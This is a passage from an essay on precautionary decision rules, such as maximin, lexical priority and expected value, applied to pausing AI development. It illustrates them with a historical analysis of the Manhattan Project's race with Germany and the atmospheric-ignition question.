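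One theorem concerns a simple rule that ranks options only by their chance of a fatal outcome, with a lower chance ranking higher and equal chances ranking equally. This conflicts with the principle that, other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better. Suppose that two options each carry a 10 per cent chance of a fatal outcome. The first has a 9 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of something worse, while the second has a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 9 per cent chance of something worse. The rule ranks them equally, although the first is plainly better. A lexical rule can avoid this problem if its tie-breaker takes account of how bad each catastrophe is.

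Peterson's more general theorem uses four conditions:

- **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the chooser prefers the safer one, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs.** A change in the likelihood of ordinary outcomes can exactly make up for some change in the likelihood of a fatal one. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
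- **Dominance.** If one option does at least as well as another in every state, the chooser doesn't prefer the other.
- **Ordering.** The chooser can compare any two options, and anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

No rule satisfies all four. Peterson would stop using precaution to choose between actions, but allows that it might still guide what people believe.

### Overlooking small differences in risk

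Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, reaches a similar result from weaker premises. He shows that precaution and trade-offs together violate transitivity, the part of the ordering condition that rules out cycles. His proof doesn't use dominance, and the benefits in a trade-off need only make up for the extra risk, not match it exactly.

For example, a developer might be choosing between four release dates for an advanced AI. The figures are invented, and the averages are calculated with values of 100 for prompt success, 90 for late success and 0 for catastrophe.

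| Release | Catastrophe | Late success | Prompt success | Average value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest | 5.0% | 75.0% | 20% | 87.5 |
| Late | 5.4% | 54.6% | 40% | 89.1 |
| Early | 5.8% | 34.2% | 60% | 90.8 |
| Earliest | 6.2% | 13.8% | 80% | 92.4 |

Suppose the developer ignores any difference in catastrophic risk smaller than one percentage point and gives absolute priority to larger ones. Moving one row down the table adds only 0.4 points of risk, so the developer prefers the earlier release for its other benefits. Three such steps lead from the latest date to the earliest. But the earliest date carries 1.2 points more risk than the latest, which is too much to ignore, so the developer also prefers the latest date to the earliest.

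Someone with these preferences would pay a small fee for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. The proof also assumes that the risk of catastrophe can rise far enough for precaution to apply, which few people would dispute.

Stefánsson uses AI as an example to show that people accept trade-offs. Most people who know about the warnings of existential risk still support AI research, because they expect it to reduce road deaths and make diagnoses more accurate. That shows the condition describes common attitudes, but people who want to halt the most dangerous systems think those attitudes are wrong.

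### Ignoring risks below a threshold

A defender of precaution might instead say that only risks above a fixed threshold matter. If one option's risk of catastrophe is above the threshold and another's isn't, the chooser takes the safer one. Stefánsson shows that this version can avoid cycles but, combined with a modest version of the trade-off condition, violates another requirement: if one option is at least as good as another in every part that people can assess separately, it should be at least as good overall. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston year-round.

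The requirement applies only when the parts don't affect each other. A person might want a few drinks on any given evening but prefer never drinking to drinking every evening, because the effects build up.

Suppose that a regulator's threshold is 2 per cent and that two AI projects are up for approval. Each would raise the risk of catastrophe in its own field from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The regulator looks at them one at a time, finds both below the threshold, and approves them for their benefits. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

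$$1-0.985^2\approx3.0\%,$$

compared with 1 per cent if neither goes ahead. Assessing the two projects together, the regulator would have to reject the pair.

Stefánsson's objection is practical, and he doesn't claim that this is an inconsistency in the usual sense. A regulator of farm chemicals couldn't safely judge each product when a farmer applied to use it, and would have to consider together all the chemicals that anyone might ever seek approval for. An AI regulator would have to include systems that nobody has designed yet. Counting every risk in proportion to its size avoids the problem, because small risks then count from the start.

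The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, and later Michael Huemer, raised a similar problem for absolute moral prohibitions, such as a ban on killing innocent people. If the ban forbids any chance of killing an innocent person, it rules out almost all use of lethal force in defence of others. If it allows a chance of up to 5 per cent, a guard may shoot either of two apparent attackers who each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. But the guard may not shoot both, because that carries an almost 8 per cent chance of killing an innocent person.

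### How far the theorems reach

Stefánsson notes that his results apply only when the chooser can judge at least some outcomes to be more likely than others. They therefore don't count against anyone who uses maximin because they can make no such judgements, but he believes that people are almost never in that position. For example, someone considering whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight might have good evidence that this would make a climate disaster less likely without being able to say by how much.

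Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) extends Peterson's theorems to allow for pairs of events whose likelihoods can't be compared and pairs of outcomes that can't be ranked, as when a person's patriotism conflicts with their pacifism. One of Stewart's examples of deep uncertainty is whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay large improvements in millions of lives.

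To allow for such cases, Stewart asks only which options are acceptable, not which are better. Under his version of precaution, an option is unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, with much the same provisos as Peterson's. His trade-off condition requires that the sufficiently riskier option still be acceptable in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes. These two conditions contradict each other even without assuming dominance or ordering.

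The result assumes little, which makes it general but also means it shouldn't surprise a supporter of absolute priority. Stewart's trade-off condition amounts to the claim that precaution has at least one exception, which is what absolute priority denies. Given the theorem, though, someone who accepts even one exception can't avoid the conflict by arguing that the values at stake are impossible to compare.

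### Which premises the defenders reject

Steel rejects Peterson's trade-off condition. Suppose a chooser can sort outcomes only into "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", and the evidence for them only into rough grades such as "some" and "minimal". If we then ask what extra chance of an excellent outcome exactly offsets a given extra chance of catastrophe, Steel argues, any answer would be arbitrary. This is a fair objection to Peterson's wording, but Stefánsson needs only a large enough benefit, which people can recognise without exact measurements.

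The lexical rule that Steel later developed with Bartha addresses this problem by ruling out all such trade-offs. The rule is consistent, but it requires an absolutism that defenders of precaution, as Steel had noted earlier, often dismiss as a distortion of their view.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, also rejects the trade-off condition, but for a different reason. People distinguish fatal outcomes from others because they think ordinary benefits can't make up for a fatal outcome. Peterson's condition assumes that ordinary benefits can, so Boyer-Kassem isn't surprised that combining it with this distinction leads to a contradiction.

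He also rejects Peterson's version of precaution, because it takes into account only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a team must repair a leaking nuclear plant by one of two plans. Suppose, adding numbers, that the first plan kills the team in one state with a probability of 20 per cent, and the second kills them in five separate states with a probability of 10 per cent each. Under Peterson's condition, the team should compare 20 with 10 and choose the second plan, even though its total probability of killing them is 50 per cent. Stefánsson replies that the condition applies only when each option has one fatal outcome, and that the five states should count as one. This preserves the theorem by limiting the cases it covers, and the need to merge states is similar to the problem that splitting them caused for leximin.

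Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's proof requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas many people want precaution most when they can't write one, as with the unforeseen damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Stefánsson agrees that the theorems don't model such situations, but points out that nobody has a precise rule for them. The objection matters because surprise is a large part of the worry about advanced AI. However, someone who argues from a table like the one used here can't raise it, because the table already lists the states.

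### Weighing first and caution second

Stewart also discusses a rule that keeps some caution but reverses the lexical order. The chooser starts with a range of reasonable probabilities and keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of them. Of these, the chooser takes the one whose lowest expected value is highest.

Suppose two views of the AI decision both seem reasonable. On the pessimistic view, the probability is 40 per cent that alignment fails (states A and B), 50 per cent for state C and 10 per cent for state D. On the optimistic view, these probabilities are 2, 93 and 5 per cent.

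| Option | Expected value, pessimistic view | Expected value, optimistic view | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build | 60 | 98 | 60 |
| Coordinated pause | 81 | 85.5 | 81 |

A Coordinated pause is better than a Unilateral pause on both views, so the Unilateral pause is eliminated. Build and a Coordinated pause each rank first on one view, so both remain, and the Coordinated pause is chosen because its lowest expected value is higher than Build's. Adding a one-in-a-million state to both views would hardly change these expected values.

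The rule can rank the options only if the chooser can exclude some probabilities. Otherwise, all three options have a lowest expected value of 0 and tie, as they do under maximin.

### Absolute priority in the choice between building and pausing

In the table, the lexical rule chooses between Build and a Coordinated pause as maxipok does, by comparing $P(D)$ with $P(A)+P(B)$. Suppose the best estimates are 9.99 per cent for D, 10 per cent for A and B together, and 80.01 per cent for C. The rule favours a Coordinated pause, although the pause has an expected value of 81 and Build has one of 90. If the estimate for D rises to 10.01 per cent, the rule favours Build. Published estimates of the danger from misaligned AI differ by tens of percentage points, and nobody knows the yearly risk of other disasters, so no evidence could support a choice that depends on a hundredth of a point.

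The two risks are almost never exactly equal, so in practice the number of people who would die during a pause would never affect the decision.

When the difference in risk is large, the lexical rule doesn't need precise estimates. If A and B together have a probability of 25 per cent and D has 5 per cent, the rule favours a Coordinated pause, but so does expected value, by 85.5 to 75. In this table, the two approaches give different results only when the difference in risk is small compared with what else is at stake, and small differences are the hardest to estimate.

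The obvious repair of treating two risks as equal when they are too close to tell apart brings back an earlier problem. It ignores small differences, which is how the developer with four release dates ended up with circular preferences.

A large but finite weight avoids the circle. Suppose catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead of 0, and both risks are near 10 per cent. A Coordinated pause then has the higher expected value if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. At −100,000, a reduction of about 0.009 points is enough. A chooser can use any finite weight, however large, without violating continuity, but must defend the number.

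## Building the atomic bomb before Germany

The physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb saw that both building it and holding back could end in catastrophe. If the Allies held back, Nazi Germany might build the bomb first and use it to dominate the world. If the Allies went ahead, some of the physicists briefly feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. One of them, Arthur Compton, said that igniting the atmosphere would be worse than Nazi domination.

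### What the Allies knew, and when

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy. By the following spring, the German war office had a secret nuclear project, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). In August 1939, the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might build it first.

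Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two exiled physicists in Britain, argued in a memorandum that Britain should start work on an atomic bomb as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with it. They reasoned that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one.

The German and American programmes diverged in June 1942. Germany's physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash programme, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). German research continued, but the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* notes that it never grew into a large industrial programme like the Manhattan Project.

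The Allies didn't know this. In the same month, Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about German progress and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. The fear then faded slowly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
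| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, replies that he can't accept this as final |
| June 1944 | The American secretary of war tells members of Congress about a "serious race with Germany", in the past tense |
| November 1944 | The Alsos mission concludes that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon |
| 24 December 1944 | The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who has left the project, sails for Britain |
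| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

Groves had set up the Alsos mission to find out how far the Germans had got. Its officers and scientists followed the invading armies, searched laboratories, read documents, questioned German physicists and tested river water for radioactivity. Groves was not fully convinced that Germany had no bomb until the spring of 1945, after the Allies had seized the German scientists and their equipment.

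Meanwhile, the project had taken on other purposes. More than a year before the Normandy landings, American officials discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a Japanese fleet at anchor. According to Groves's summary of the meeting, quoted by Arjun Makhijani, this was because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to go off. Japan had no prospect of building a bomb. About 140,000 people had died from the bombing of Hiroshima by the end of 1945, and Ord puts the deaths at Nagasaki at about 60 per cent of Hiroshima's.

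### Whether the bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, a group under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was studying whether an atomic explosion could set off a much larger one by fusing light nuclei. Edward Teller, a member of the group, noticed that the heat of a bomb might also make nuclei in the surrounding air or water fuse. If this fusion released enough heat to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world.

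Hans Bethe, another member of the group, dismissed the idea at once. Teller soon agreed after further calculations. He had made very pessimistic assumptions, and without them the calculations no longer predicted a runaway reaction.

The surviving written argument is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the war ended, though some retellings place it before the Trinity test. The wartime calculations may have taken a different form.

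The report treats the problem as a budget. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, the air gains energy. Hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes easily through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so the authors calculated a safety factor,

$$\text{safety factor}=\frac{\text{energy lost}}{\text{energy gained}},$$

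and a value above 1 means that the reaction dies out. Where they were uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided.

Even so, the losses were larger at every temperature. The worry was that the factor fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of some 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, while the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium. In a fireball that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out (called Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton) and carry off still more energy.

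The report ends less confidently than it begins. It doesn't rule out some more complicated kind of burning, and it calls for further work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Two physicists at the Livermore laboratory returned to the question in 1979 and concluded that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Bethe had never doubted it. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, he called ignition "incredibly impossible" and credited Konopinski with settling the matter.

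By the time of the Trinity test, the physicists could joke about the danger of destroying the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Enrico Fermi took bets at Los Alamos on whether the explosion would wipe out all life on Earth.

Ord is less satisfied with how the physicists handled the risk. Secrecy prevented outside review, and they badly wanted the bomb to be possible. He would have liked a "red team" to argue against going ahead and an independent group to repeat the analysis. He cites the 1954 Castle Bravo test as evidence that good physicists can get such things wrong. The Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got about 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

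A calculation that shows a disaster to be impossible therefore leaves some risk, because the calculation may be mistaken:

$$P(\text{ignition})=P(\text{serious error})\times P(\text{ignition, given the error}).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 1 per cent chance of a serious error in the calculation, and that one in a thousand such errors would have ended in ignition. The risk would then be ten in a million. Making the calculation more precise would not lower that risk, but having a second team check it might.

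### Compton's ranking and the three-in-a-million figure

When Oppenheimer told Compton about Teller's idea, Compton would rather have accepted "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk the end of the human race, according to a recollection that Ord quotes. He didn't ask how likely ignition was. As he worded it, any chance of ignition outweighed the whole of Nazi rule, which gives avoiding extinction absolute priority.

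The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. This contradicts his own recollection, in which any chance of ignition was too much.

There are good reasons to distrust the number, which comes second-hand, many years after the event. Some writers give three in a million as the physicists' estimate of the risk, while others give it as the most that Compton would accept. LA-602 contains no probability. It compares energy losses with energy gains, and turning its ratio of 1.6 into a probability would require a further judgement about how wrong the analysis might be. When another physicist revived the fear in 1975, Bethe published a rebuttal.

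Wherever the figure came from, a risk of three in a million would matter very little to someone using expected value. It would lower an option's expected value by at least ten points only if extinction were rated over three million points below the alternative. Someone who counts all future generations might accept such a gap, but would then have to explain how they chose its size.

### The choice as a table

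Suppose the Allies could either build the bomb or hold back, and did not know whether Germany would build one if they held back, or whether an atomic explosion could ignite the air. The values below are invented to show the structure of the choice. Extinction is worth 0 and Nazi rule with a monopoly on the bomb is worth 20, which matches Compton's ranking of the two.

| Option | 1: Germany would succeed, air can't ignite | 2: Germany would fail, air can't ignite | 3: Germany would succeed, air can ignite | 4: Germany would fail, air can ignite | Worst case | Largest regret |
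|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build the bomb | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Hold back | 20 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 |

The score of 70 is for a war in which each side deters the other. If Germany fails to build a bomb, the Allies win whether or not they build one, but building it lowers the score by ten points because an arms race follows.

Compton's conclusion doesn't follow from maximin once state 3 is included. He ranked Nazi rule above extinction, so he preferred to hold back, but in state 3 holding back also ends in extinction because the Germans ignite the air. Ord makes the same point about Teller's discovery, noting that a secret German project could have triggered the disaster just as an American one could. Both options therefore have a worst case of 0, and maximin permits either.

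One could answer that the Germans would have found the danger and stopped. They did at least think about it. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave no final answer when asked whether a chain reaction might run out of control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect. If this concern would have stopped them, state 3 can be ruled out, the worst case of holding back is 20, and maximin supports Compton.

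Minimax regret favours holding back whether or not state 3 is included. The Allies' regret would be 90 points if they ignited the air when Germany was going to fail anyway, but only 50 if they held back and Germany gained a monopoly. Minimax regret would favour building only if Nazi rule were valued below −20, which is well below the value assigned to extinction.

All of this changes once the physicists rule out ignition, and changes again once Alsos rules out a German bomb.

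| What the chooser still thinks possible | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| All four states, as in the summer of 1942 | Tie | Hold back |
| States 1 and 2, after the ignition calculations | Build | Build |
| State 2 only, after the Alsos findings | Hold back | Hold back |

The values and rules stay the same throughout, and only the evidence changes. In the last row, the chooser hardly needs a rule. Someone could still reasonably give building the higher value if they believed the bomb would save more lives by ending the war with Japan than an arms race would put at risk.

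The middle row also shows why both rules are poor guides to when to stop. They favour building as long as a German bomb remains possible, however unlikely. Groves reasoned in much this way in January 1944, when he told the British that he couldn't disregard a German bomb until he had explained away every report that pointed to one. With the same values, someone using expected value would stop once the chance of German success fell below one in six. That might have been as early as the end of 1943, when the British reached their conclusion, and was surely no later than November 1944.

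### Whether the Allies were right to race

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939 and for some years afterwards. Germany had discovered fission and started an official programme early. In April 1942 its physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Ord points out that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a bomb. Its great weakness was a lack of scientists, since about half of its leading nuclear physicists had emigrated after Hitler came to power, and some were working for the Allies.

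Ord concludes that racing was a reasonable way to prevent a German monopoly. Belfield and Ruhl present the Manhattan Project as a warning against mistaken races, but still think the American scientists were "surely right" to urge it in 1942, given how little they knew. Judging them wrong relies on information they didn't have. Einstein, for example, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail.

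The decision to continue is much harder to defend. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalls that he joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their own project, he asked to leave.

He also asked why so few others did the same. The most common reason his colleagues gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that even together these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

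In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat was partly pushed out of the project. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and the head of the British team had diplomatic reasons to want only British members. Rotblat himself had warned that his essay left out personal matters that were not unimportant. He may therefore be a poorer example of individual conscience than people usually suppose. The more important evidence is that the rest of the project, with thousands of people and a vast budget, continued at full speed after losing its original reason.

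The race against Germany also helped start one with the Soviet Union. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and Ord thinks the scientists' work did "quite a lot" to speed up the Soviet weapon. Signs of the American project had also slightly accelerated the German one.

It's less clear that holding back would have avoided an arms race. *reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and probably in several countries at about the same time. The essay argues that a pause on AI would likewise make little long-term difference and leave more parties ready to build at once. The claim about the bomb is plausible, since five countries had programmes during the war and there was more than one workable way to build one. But a few years can matter a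 great deal, since no one could have used a bomb in that war if none had been built before August 1945.

The Allies also had options besides building alone or holding back alone. Allied saboteurs attacked the Norwegian heavy-water supply that German reactor work depended on. To prevent an arms race, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before it was used and bringing them in as partners. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill refused. In hindsight, the offer would have revealed little, because Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets, although nobody knows whether Stalin would have cooperated.

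American experts repeated the Manhattan Project's mistake in the late 1950s, when they believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles and pressed for a rapid build-up. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. The two cases show that able people with access to secrets can believe for years in a race that isn't happening. They don't show how often such fears are wrong, because Belfield and Ruhl chose them to illustrate mistaken races.

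### A rule for stopping

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders applies this history to AI. He worked on safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. He writes that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to build the bomb.

He proposes that anyone in a race write down in advance when and how they would stop. They might stop, for example, if they gained a large lead or if something made the rival less dangerous. He also proposes that they keep checking how close the rival is, so that they don't "race [their] own shadow". For an AI company, he thinks stopping would mean moving staff from building more capable models to making existing ones more reliable, since sending everybody home is unrealistic.

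"No longer likely" is a better test than the one Groves used, because it lets people act while some doubt remains. But it requires a judgement of probability, which a strict follower of maximin refuses to make. Writing the condition down early also helps, because people set it before they are invested in the project. By late 1944, Rotblat's colleagues had spent years on the bomb and wanted to see it work, so they were poorly placed to decide whether it was still needed.

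Under this test, most AI developers wouldn't have to stop today. The leading American companies are only months apart by Amodei's estimate, so none of them can say that its rivals have dropped out. Saunders adds that a competitor close behind may have got there by copying, in which case it may not be able to overtake. This point may matter more for China.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

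Frisch and Peierls could hope that an Allied bomb would deter Germany from using one, because a bomb is used only when somebody decides to use it. Misaligned AI may act without anyone's decision, and a developer can't deter a rival's misaligned system by building another. The logic of deterrence applies more closely to the fear that a rival government will control aligned AI and use it to rule, because that fear is about what people would do with a tool that works.

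Misaligned AI resembles the ignition of the atmosphere more than it resembles the bomb, since misaligned AI and ignition would each kill the builder along with everyone else. But if the air could ignite, an American explosion would have ignited it just as surely as a German one. The wartime case therefore has nothing like state C in the AI table, in which a careful builder succeeds and careless rivals fail. Being more careful than a rival wouldn't have helped anyone in 1942, so this precedent doesn't support AI developers who say that they must race because they are more careful than their rivals.

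The physicists could also settle their question before the test. Saunders would have accepted the Trinity test on the evidence they had, but thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. He doubts that anyone can give a comparable assurance about AI, because there is no theory of these systems that would let them calculate the risk. The best he expects is a documented argument that a system is safe, which the scientific community broadly accepts and extensive testing supports. A developer in that position can't rule out catastrophe the way the physicists did in 1942, and has to keep treating it as a possible outcome when deciding what to do.

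Rivals' progress in AI is easier to follow in some ways than Germany's progress towards a bomb was. Anyone can compare the AI models that companies release, and analysts can track the construction of data centres. The Allies had no German products to test, and had to infer the state of the German programme from spies' reports, the movements of physicists and, late in the war, captured papers.

In other respects, judging a rival's progress is harder with AI than it was with the bomb. A bomb needed enormous factories, so their absence in Germany was strong evidence that no bomb was coming. An AI company can improve its algorithms without building new facilities, and can keep its best model secret. Belfield and Ruhl also cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and draw others into a costly effort to match it. Saunders therefore wants anyone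 who proposes to race China to rely on people who track actual Chinese data centres rather than on rough guesses about how fast China could build them.
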